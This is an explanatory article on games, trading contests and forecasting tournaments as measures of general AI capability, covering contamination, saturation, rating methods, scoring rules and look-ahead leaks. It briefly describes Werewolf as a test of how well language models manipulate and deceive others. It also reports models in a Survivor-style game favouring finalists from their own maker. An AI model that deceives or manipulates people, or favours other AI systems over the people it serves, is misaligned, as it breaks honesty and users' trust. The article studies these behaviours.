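# Competitive arenas such as markets and forecasting tournaments as measures of general AI capability

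## What is a competitive arena, and how does it differ from a fixed test?

A competitive arena is a test in which an AI system's score depends on how well it does relative to opponents, which may be other AI systems, people or both. Examples include a chess league between chatbots, a contest in which AI systems trade shares, and a tournament in which AI systems and human forecasters put probabilities on the same future events. Most systems that researchers now enter in arenas are large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

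The usual alternative to an arena is a fixed test, or static benchmark, which gives every system the same questions or tasks and grades them against the same answers or checks. Researchers are interested in arenas largely because fixed tests become less useful over time.

### Fixed tests, contamination and saturation

In a fixed test, someone writes the questions and records the right answers, each model answers every question, and a program calculates the percentage correct. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform for games between language models, names three that the field has long relied on: MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for mathematical reasoning and HellaSwag for common sense. Such tests are simple to run and cheap to repeat. A score of 80% means the same thing whoever else has taken the test, so a laboratory can compare this year's model with one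 from three years ago.

The comparison fails if a model has already seen the answers. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and test questions end up in that text too. When test questions or answers reach a model through its training data, which is called contamination, its score overstates its ability. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), citing work by Yang and colleagues, notes that translating or rewording the questions is not enough to prevent contamination.

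Test designers can instead keep the questions secret, but this helps less than one might expect. The ARC Prize Foundation scored the first two versions of its ARC-AGI puzzle test on puzzles that no AI developer could see. In those versions, a player studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could still train a model for the secret puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process for up to millions of puzzles. If the secret puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, the model will have practised on puzzles close to nearly all of them.

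The foundation believes that this has happened, by accident or by design. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as bare numbers. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. It is harder to judge how many points the familiarity added to its score.

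The other weakness is saturation, which happens when the best systems score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, went most of the way to saturation in eight months. Its players have to discover the rules and goals of small turn-based games by acting on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. About 500 members of the public supplied the human standard.

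When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored under 1%. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 99.95% for GPT-6 on September 2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 on November 17.

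The two highest figures come from an adapted setup. In the standard setup, every model runs inside the same bare program, and only the notes it saves carry over from one move to the next. The adapted setup adds memory features that the model's maker designed for it, which also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports 70.3% and 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

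Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the setup. In ARC Prize's table, six releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score between 96% and 100%, too close together to rank reliably. On the standard setup, the scores Faisal gives are much further apart, at 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the test. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quoted the researcher Samuel Albanie as saying "arc-agi-3 is dead".

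A test with a ceiling also can't measure differences above it. With the adapted setup and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person, and a scale that ends near human performance can show little of that margin. ARC Prize adds that saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove a system has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

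The usual remedy is a harder test, and the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. But a new test has a new scale, and Murphy points out that progress then becomes hard to follow over time. Murphy cites one response, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure so that models can be compared even if they were evaluated on different tests.

### Three kinds of arena

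ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, but it is still a fixed test. One of its games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The patrols follow set rules that are the same for every player. When GPT-6 Astra played with access to programming tools, it wrote a small program that modelled their movements. A player with such a model can predict where the patrols will go.

An adaptive opponent changes its behaviour in response to the system under test. A poker player who folds to every large bet will do well until the other player notices, and then badly. A model cannot memorise the right moves beforehand, because they depend on the opponent and what that opponent has learned so far. Chess, poker and the bluffing game Werewolf all work this way, and all three are included in Game Arena, the platform that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe. Opponents respond most directly in games, because players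 choose each move in response to the previous one.

In a market, the response comes through the price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a central bank cuts interest rates next month trades at 40 cents. A system that reads the latest inflation figures and puts the chance of a cut at 60% can expect to make 20 cents on each contract. But other traders read the same figures, and if they buy first and push the price to 58 cents, the system can expect to make only 2 cents with an equally good estimate. This can happen even if they don't know the system exists. The system's own purchases also raise the price, so a strategy that makes money on a small scale may stop making money on a large one.

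A forecasting tournament involves less adaptation. Competitors put probabilities on events such as elections or wars, and a scoring rule compares the probabilities with what happened. Better rivals raise the standard, but they cannot change the event. In fact a forecaster can have a score with no rivals at all: Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes an index from ForecastBench, a project that compares AI and human forecasters, on which a permanent guess of 50-50 earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. What separates this from a fixed test is that nobody knows the answers when the questions go out. (That rivals cannot touch the event is a slight idealisation. As Harford notes, people often make predictions in order to shape the future, and a forecast that governments act on may alter what it describes.)

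| | Who adapts | What settles the result | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Nobody | Stored answers or an automatic check | Minutes to days |
| Game | The opponent, at each move | The rules of the game | Minutes to hours for one game; far longer for a reliable ranking |
| Market | Other traders, through the price | The event, for a contract on an event; later prices, for shares | Days to years |
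| Forecasting tournament | Rivals, from one question to the next | The event | Days to years |

When a share-trading contest ends, a portfolio is worth whatever other traders will pay for it that day, and they may be wrong about its value. A forecast of a 90% chance of rain is scored by whether it rains, so the score doesn't depend on other people's opinions in the same way.

Unlike a fixed test score, a score from any of the three kinds of arena measures a system only relative to a particular set of opponents. It may rise because the system improved or because somebody removed a strong rival.

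### Arenas that run on votes

Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena for language models, belongs to none of these kinds. Chiang and colleagues described it in 2024. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site ranks the models from many such votes. Visitors keep bringing new requests, which makes the test hard to memorise. Murphy credits Chatbot Arena as the inspiration for *Agent Island*. But neither model can see or respond to the other's answer, so the opponents are not adaptive. The votes also depend on taste. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that voters apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long answers and flattery. They make the same complaint about MT-bench, in which a strong language model is the judge.

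That is a fair objection to using votes to measure reasoning or strategy. It is weaker if the aim is to learn which assistant people prefer to use, since the goal is then to measure their taste.

The distinction between votes and outcomes is also not always clear. Murphy's arena is a game based on the television show *Survivor*, in which seven models talk in private, make public pitches and vote one another out, and the eliminated models choose the winner. The game tests the ability to win votes, because the voters are players whom the finalists have had a chance to persuade or betray. Even so, the result depended partly on which models were voting. Across 999 games, models from a finalist's own maker were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back it than other models were (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8).

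### Games and forecasting before language models

Contests between people and machines are much older than chatbots. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching huge numbers of positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top Go player, in 2016 by combining search with neural networks trained on human games and self-play. Its successor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi starting from only the rules. Poker differs from these games because players can't see each other's cards. Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in ordinary language and can break them.

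Each of these systems was a specialist. Deep Blue could not play poker, and its victory was poor evidence of ability at anything except chess. The ARC Prize Foundation goes further in *ARC-AGI-3* and attributes superhuman performance at tasks like Go to shortcuts of memorisation and retrieval. That seems harsh on AlphaGo, which searched ahead in positions nobody had played before, but it is reasonable to worry that enough practice at one game can produce a champion with no wider ability. Language models are different because one model can play many different games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten of them play chess, poker and Werewolf without tools or game-specific training.

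Forecasting contests have a separate origin. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to collect political and economic predictions from experts and check whether they came true. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, found the experts barely more accurate than chance. Between 2011 and 2015 he and his colleagues entered teams of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters, the subject of a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. Harford sees the same purpose in putting such questions to AI systems. Like experts, language models are good at explaining their views plausibly, and whether their predictions come true is a check on those explanations.

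### The two claims made for arenas

Supporters of arenas claim that they measure general capability better than fixed tests do, because improving opponents keep the test hard and memorized answers are of little use against a player who responds. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also argue that the skills games require, such as planning, reading an opponent and handling risk, apply directly to financial strategy and disaster response. This argument needs evidence that models which win at poker also do better at other work. Murphy says that a new model can in principle always beat the current leader, but cautions that an arena could also saturate if new models stopped getting better at its game.

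The other claim is that arenas can measure dangerous abilities. In Werewolf, some players must lie and others must catch them, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe the game as a safe place to test how well a model manipulates others and resists manipulation. A fixed list of questions has no other players to deceive. However, the rules of Werewolf require the werewolf to lie, so a model that lies convincingly has shown a capability (what it can do when it tries) but not necessarily a propensity (what it tends to do unprompted). Murphy similarly cautions that nothing of value is at stake in *Agent Island*, so behaviour there may not carry over to settings where something is.

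## How is a contest turned into a score?

A game produces wins and losses, a forecasting tournament produces probabilities and outcomes, and a market produces a daily record of a portfolio's value, so each needs a different calculation to produce a score.

### Ratings for games

The simplest score for a league is the share of games a player wins, but that flatters anyone who mostly met weak opponents. A rating corrects for the schedule. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. Chess players know the usual formula as Elo, after Arpad Elo, and statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model:

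expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player's expected score in a game is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's to 0.64. In the chess league that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished 392 rating points above GPT-5.2. That gap gives Gemini an expected score of about 0.905, or about 90 points from 100 games against GPT-5.2.

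Elo's own method adjusts the ratings after every game. The new rating is the old one plus K × (result − expected score), where K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a favourite with an expected score of 0.905 gains 3 points for a win and loses 29 for a defeat. The order of the games affects the final ratings because each adjustment starts from the current ratings. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models play five board games, ran each tournament three times in random order and averaged the results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead fitted all their chess ratings at once to the complete set of results, so the order of the games had no effect.

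The formula changes slightly when there are more than two players. In Murphy's seven-player game, each model has a positive skill number, and its chance of winning is that number divided by the total skill at the table. A model with a skill of 3 at a table that adds up to 12 should win a quarter of its games. This is called the Plackett–Luce model, and with two players it is the same as Bradley–Terry.

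Poker doesn't need a rating, because chips already measure the margin of victory. The usual score is the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

### Where the scale starts

The Elo formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. Whoever runs the ratings therefore has to choose a zero point. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues assigned zero to their lowest-rated chess model, DeepSeek V3.2. A rating of 1,000 in their league means 1,000 points above DeepSeek V3.2. If a weaker model joined and was assigned zero instead, every other rating would rise.

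Engines of known strength can anchor the rating scale. The same researchers matched their models against the chess program Stockfish at several skill settings, each with an approximate rating on CCRL, a public rating list for chess engines. A model that breaks even with a setting rated 1,500 is rated about 1,500 itself, and one that falls between two settings gets a rating between theirs. The researchers caution that the estimates are less reliable for models outside the range of the engines. CCRL's ratings come from engines playing each other, so even a good anchor only links the models' ratings to those of another group of players.

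### Rock, paper, scissors

Under the Elo formula, advantages add up. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A must be 200 above C and should score 0.76 against it. Real contests need not work this way. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, a pattern called non-transitivity. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to show how ratings fail. If three players each always play a different move, they all win half their games and get the same rating. The formula then predicts an even contest in every pairing, although one player in each pairing always beats the other.

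If a second, identical scissors player joins and everyone plays everyone else equally often, rock beats two of its three opponents and paper loses to two of its three.

| Player | Average score, three players | Average score, with a second scissors | Fitted Elo rating, with a second scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 2/3 | +92 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/3 | −92 |
| Scissors (each) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

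Rock is now rated about 183 points above paper, although no player has become better or worse. A gap of that size implies that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, even though rock always loses to paper.

Adding copies of a player can distort Elo ratings because of how the ratings are fitted. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. These totals can match even when the predictions for individual pairings are badly wrong. If results followed the Elo formula, extra copies would change average win rates but not the gaps between ratings, so copies distort ratings only when the formula describes the contest poorly.

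Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle among three real Go programs, two versions of AlphaGo and the older Zen. The first AlphaGo version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

It is less clear how common cycles are among language models. Zhou and colleagues counted an average of 93 cycles of wins and losses per tournament at Gomoku (five in a row) and 8 at chess. At noughts and crosses, one cycle included 19 of the 20 models. But each pair met only once per tournament, and a single lucky win can create a cycle. Werewolf results from Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that luck matters a great deal in producing cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while the full set of 31,472 games contained none. I would therefore treat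 a cycle in a small league as probably noise until more games confirm it.

### Ratings that ignore copies

One remedy is to rate each player with more than one number. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each Go program two numbers in addition to its Elo rating, which allows the formula to represent a cycle. This version picked the right favourite in all three pairings. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate these ratings by adding copies of a player.

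Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, Nash averaging, solves this problem. In this method, two imaginary managers each choose a mixture of players, such as 70% rock and 30% paper, and then draw one player from it at random for a match. A mixture is in equilibrium if no other mixture has an advantage over it. For rock, paper and scissors, that means a third of each. When a second scissors joins, the two scissors share a third between them, and the method uses the most even split, a sixth each. A player's score is its average advantage against the equilibrium mixture, measured as the logarithm of the odds of winning. The original example has wins of about 99%, because certain wins would make the odds infinite. Every player scores zero both before and after the second scissors joins.

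The same method works for fixed tests, where the redundancy is in the tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. The best programs beat the human on a plain average but tied with the human under Nash averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the collection of games was biased towards those that suited the programs. I think that is reasonable, but the tie is weak evidence of equal ability, because the method gives the same score to every player in the equilibrium mixture.

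With Nash averaging, a small change in the results can shift all the weight from a mixture to a single player, and the user has no say in which tasks count. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that a ranking may rest on just a few tasks when data on many more are available. A hospital that cares more about diagnosis than billing may want diagnosis to count several times over, but a method that ignores duplicate tasks can't give it that extra weight.

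Arenas that run on votes receive many requests that test the same skills. If half the visitors want help with Python, a model's average score largely reflects its skill at Python. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept releasing whichever new model would earn the highest rating. When the ratings used Elo, the models specialised in skills that the initial requests over-represented.

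Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, a game with three players. One picks a request, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. The king and the rebel each gain when a judge prefers their model's answer. The first player gains when the judge sees a clear difference between the answers, whichever is better, and so looks for requests that separate strong models. In equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A model's rating is what the king would gain or lose by switching to it. Such a game can have many equilibria, so Liu and colleagues use a measure of variety that treats identical choices as one to select among them.

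Liu and colleagues tried this on 500 requests and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added duplicates of requests on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped a long way after 250 duplicates, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although near copies moved the rankings gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro's first place deserves little weight because it was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective ranking. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that also ignores copies and covers contests with any number of players whose interests only partly conflict.

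A plain win rate in Werewolf mixes a model's skill with its luck in drawing an easy role, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a version of the three-player method with roles in place of requests. It ranked the eight models in the same order as ordinary Elo, as one would expect from data without cycles, and had narrower margins of error.

### Scoring a forecast

The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and AI systems, recommends scoring forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The FAQ shows that a simpler rule, awarding the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. Under the simpler rule, an honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average,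 but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p has an expected score of:

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster can't change it. The second part is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when p equals q. A person who believes 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 0.8 and 0.17 for reporting 0.9.

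The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which limits how much a forecaster can lose.

Both scores depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get a near-perfect score on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Metaculus's peer score deals with this by comparing forecasters on the same question:

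peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among the other forecasters)

Here p is the probability each forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8, a single rival gives it 0.6, and the event happens, the forecaster scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about +29, and the rival scores about −29. If the event doesn't happen, the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome are 0.2 and 0.4, so the forecaster scores about −69. The scores on a question always add up to zero. Forecasters still maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe, because they cannot influence their rivals' part of the formula.

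When only two forecasters or teams are involved, this is the head-to-head score, and it translates back into probabilities. Metaculus reports that a team of AI forecasters averaged −20.03 against its paid human experts in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Since e^(−0.20) is about 0.82, an average of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the true outcome 18% less probability than the experts did, say 57% where they gave 70%. At −1.25 the shortfall is about 1%, or 69% against 70%. (For questions about quantities, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, the comparison is between probability densities.)

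An average of about −20 may not reflect a team's typical performance. A team could also get that score by matching the experts on 19 questions and, on the twentieth, giving 1% to the actual outcome when the experts gave it 50%.

### What a prize for first place does

Proper scoring rules reward honesty when forecasters care about their expected score, but many tournaments reward rank instead. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, with two forecasters, a single event and a prize for the better score. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports her true belief, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance, and her expected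 Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.18.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He said afterwards that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with a single winner can always strictly reward honesty only if chance plays some part in choosing the winner. They propose holding a lottery for each event, giving better forecasts better odds, and awarding the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins. I suspect few organisers will want to use this method, because the entrant with the best forecasts can still lose by chance.

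Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities for a better chance at the top few places. In March 2024, Metaculus changed its rules so that each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, calculated that this change would have reduced the best forecaster's average share in past tournaments from 41% to 21%.

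Squaring the total still favours risk a little, because the average squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance. If the questions are independent, the variance grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the square of the average total grows with the square of that number, so risk matters relatively less as questions are added. This fits Metaculus's claim that the method is "essentially proper" in a tournament with enough independent questions. A ranking from a short contest with one large prize is weaker evidence of accuracy.

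### Returns, risk and alpha

A trading contest that rewards the highest return has the same flaw. Among many equally skilled entrants, the winner will probably be one who took large risks and was lucky.

Return is the gain divided by the starting value, so a portfolio that grows from $10,000 to $11,200 in a year has returned 12%. The Sharpe ratio takes risk into account:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) / standard deviation of returns

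If cash earns 4%, a system that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 8% has a Sharpe ratio of 1. A system with the same return and a standard deviation of 32% has a ratio of 0.25. Borrowing at the cash rate to double every position doubles both the return above cash and the standard deviation, so bigger bets alone don't improve the ratio.

The Sharpe ratio can still mistake a rising market for skill. In a good year for shares, a fund that simply holds all of them will have a high ratio. Analysts therefore run a regression, which fits a straight line through the returns of many days or months:

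system's return − cash = alpha + beta × (market's return − cash) + error

Beta measures how strongly a system's returns move with the market's. Alpha is the part of the system's average return that beta doesn't explain, and it may reflect skill. Suppose the market beats cash by 20 percentage points over a year, and a system with a beta of 1.5 beats cash by 33. Beta accounts for 1.5 × 20, or 30 points, and alpha is the remaining 3.

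A model's estimated alpha depends on what the analyst counts as exposure. A model that bought only technology companies during a technology boom may show a large alpha when the regression includes only the whole market, and none when it also includes technology shares. Chance also affects the estimate, especially over a short record.

### When the field changes

Like peer scores, investors' alphas against the whole market average zero, before costs and weighted by portfolio size, because together the investors hold that market. One trader's positive alpha therefore requires another's negative alpha, and a system can lose its alpha without getting any worse if the traders it was profiting from improve or leave.

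The other scores also depend on who else is competing. The forecast of 0.8 that earned +29 against a rival at 0.6 would have earned −12 against a rival at 0.9. In Game Arena's poker league, Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings but came third because it won so heavily against weak opponents. Murphy's ratings assume that a model's skill is the same whoever else is playing, but he notes that this assumption is questionable because models tend to vote for finalists from their own maker.

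Arenas for language models are especially prone to this because companies replace their models every few months. A 2026 rating and a 2027 rating are comparable only if enough of the same opponents play in both leagues. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list maintaining that overlap as models retire as one of the problems they have not yet solved.

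## Do arenas avoid contamination and saturation?

The case for arenas as a lasting test runs in four steps:

1. The right answer in an arena does not exist when a model's training ends, because it depends on a future event or an opponent's next move.
2. A model cannot memorise an answer that does not exist, so contamination cannot inflate its score.
3. The opponents get better over time.
4. A test whose opponents keep getting better never becomes too easy.

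The argument that arenas prevent memorisation is strongest for live events. A model that finished training in June cannot have read October's share prices, and *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gives this as a reason to have models trade on live prices and news.

But forecasts of live events can take a long time to score. A developer comparing two versions of a model can't wait a year to score a question about next year's inflation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) explains that researchers therefore rely on backtests. They pick a past date, give the model only the information available then, and score its forecasts against what has happened since. The answers already exist, often in public, so the test works only if none of them reaches the model. Information from after the chosen date that reaches the model is called a look-ahead leak.

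### News that arrives too early

Suppose a company publishes its results at 4:05 pm, after the New York stock market closes at 4 pm. A backtest that matches news to prices by calendar date pairs the results with that day's closing price. The simulated trader can then buy at a price set before the news came out.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much this matters using rta-bench-1, a backtest in which language models trade large US shares. Wang tested a simple rule on data from 2026: buy a share for one day after a headline reports good earnings or a raised outlook, and bet against it after a bad report. With news matched by date and trades running from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade over 444 trades. When Wang replayed each headline at its publication time and traded from the next opening price,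 the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points when news was matched by date, but lost 8.3 when it was replayed at its publication time.

Early news helps a trader only if they can still trade at the old price. In another experiment, Wang gave AI agents the evening's headlines before they decided, but made them buy and sell at the next morning's opening price, which already reflected the news. Their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower than those of agents with correctly timed news (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9).

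Leaks are also easy to miss. Wang's check replaces all prices and news after a chosen day with random data and replays the model's recorded replies. If any of the model's inputs up to that day change, future information must have been leaking into them. Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks in recorded runs. With the chosen days at fixed points in each period, the check missed 12 leaks, all in 2026 runs, because the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day and none of the chosen days in 2026 was a decision day. The check caught all 48 once Wang moved the chosen days to decision days.

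### What models remember

Accurate publication times don't prevent contamination if the model learned the outcomes in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it prices or news. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80), where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data are supposed to end, the correlation was 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.55). The model also named the right direction for 75% of the 2022 moves, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

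Models differ in how much they have memorized, so memorization could distort a ranking as well as raise every score. The correlation for 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

However, Wang found no sign that GPT-5.6 Luna used its memory to forecast share moves. Its forecasts were no better when it saw the real company names and dates than when Wang hid them. Wang cautions that this may not hold for other questions. A model can use a remembered fact much more directly to answer a forecasting question such as "Will this company cut its dividend in March?" than to manage a portfolio.

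Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff should avoid contamination, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It responded that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it correctly dated their meeting to November 15. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

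A model's release date is a safer limit, because companies rarely change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) after releasing it. But the instructions a company adds to its chatbot can contain later news. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

### Leaks through searches and questions

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. Search engines can limit results by date, but Paleka and colleagues found that later information still gets through. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date.

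The order of search results can also leak information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page is old, a modern search engine may rank some higher because of later events. Deleting pages that mention those events does not fix this. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older or simpler search methods, though the pages these find may be less useful.

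The way test questions are selected can reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 builds a test from old questions whose answers are now known, including one from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can use the test's date to deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered by this kind of deduction instead of forecasting. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

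Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can give away their own answers. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless a body had been found there. Even weak classifiers, simple programs that sort questions by patterns in the wording, were right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions from the same set.

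Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof these flaws raised any system's published score. But they show that the scores are hard to trust, which is a good reason to prefer questions that are still unresolved when the model answers.

### Copying the crowd

Even when nobody knows the answer to a question, a good estimate may be public. On the prediction market Manifold, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their bets. A system that reads a market price of 70% and answers 70% will be as accurate as the market without doing any forecasting, so a finding that it matches human forecasters would show only that it can look up a number.

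Organisers can prevent AI systems from copying human forecasts by making them answer before those forecasts are visible. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, a report on a Metaculus contest in early 2025, describes two ways to do this. The Pro forecasters, people with strong records whom Metaculus pays to serve as its human standard, worked in a tournament that stayed hidden until it was over. The organisers also copied 27 questions from a public tournament into the one for AI systems, and closed the copies before the website revealed the human crowd's combined forecast. The AI systems therefore had no Metaculus forecast to copy, but they might still have found a price for the same event on another site, so hiding forecasts works best for questions that appear nowhere else.

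Paleka and colleagues propose the opposite approach, showing every system the market price and measuring how much the system improves on that price. Real trading does this automatically. If a system's forecast is just the market price, that forecast implies no expected profit from buying or selling at that price, and the system would lose money to fees.

### Familiar games

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, consider games more resistant to contamination than fixed tests because play produces new positions. But people have written a great deal about how to play long-established games such as chess and poker. Even if a model's training data did not include the exact position on the board, the model may have learned the first several moves and the standard advice for what follows.

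Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues encountered this problem with chess in Game Arena, where the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, a very popular reply to White's most common first move. They therefore added a version in which each game starts from one of 20 popular openings, after each side has made one move, and the overall ranking was similar. In the original version, their analysis with the chess engine Stockfish also found that positions were roughly balanced early on and that the stronger models pulled ahead in the middle of the game. Both results suggest that memorised openings do not explain the ranking. The new version is a mild test, though, because popular openings are likely to appear in a model's training data.

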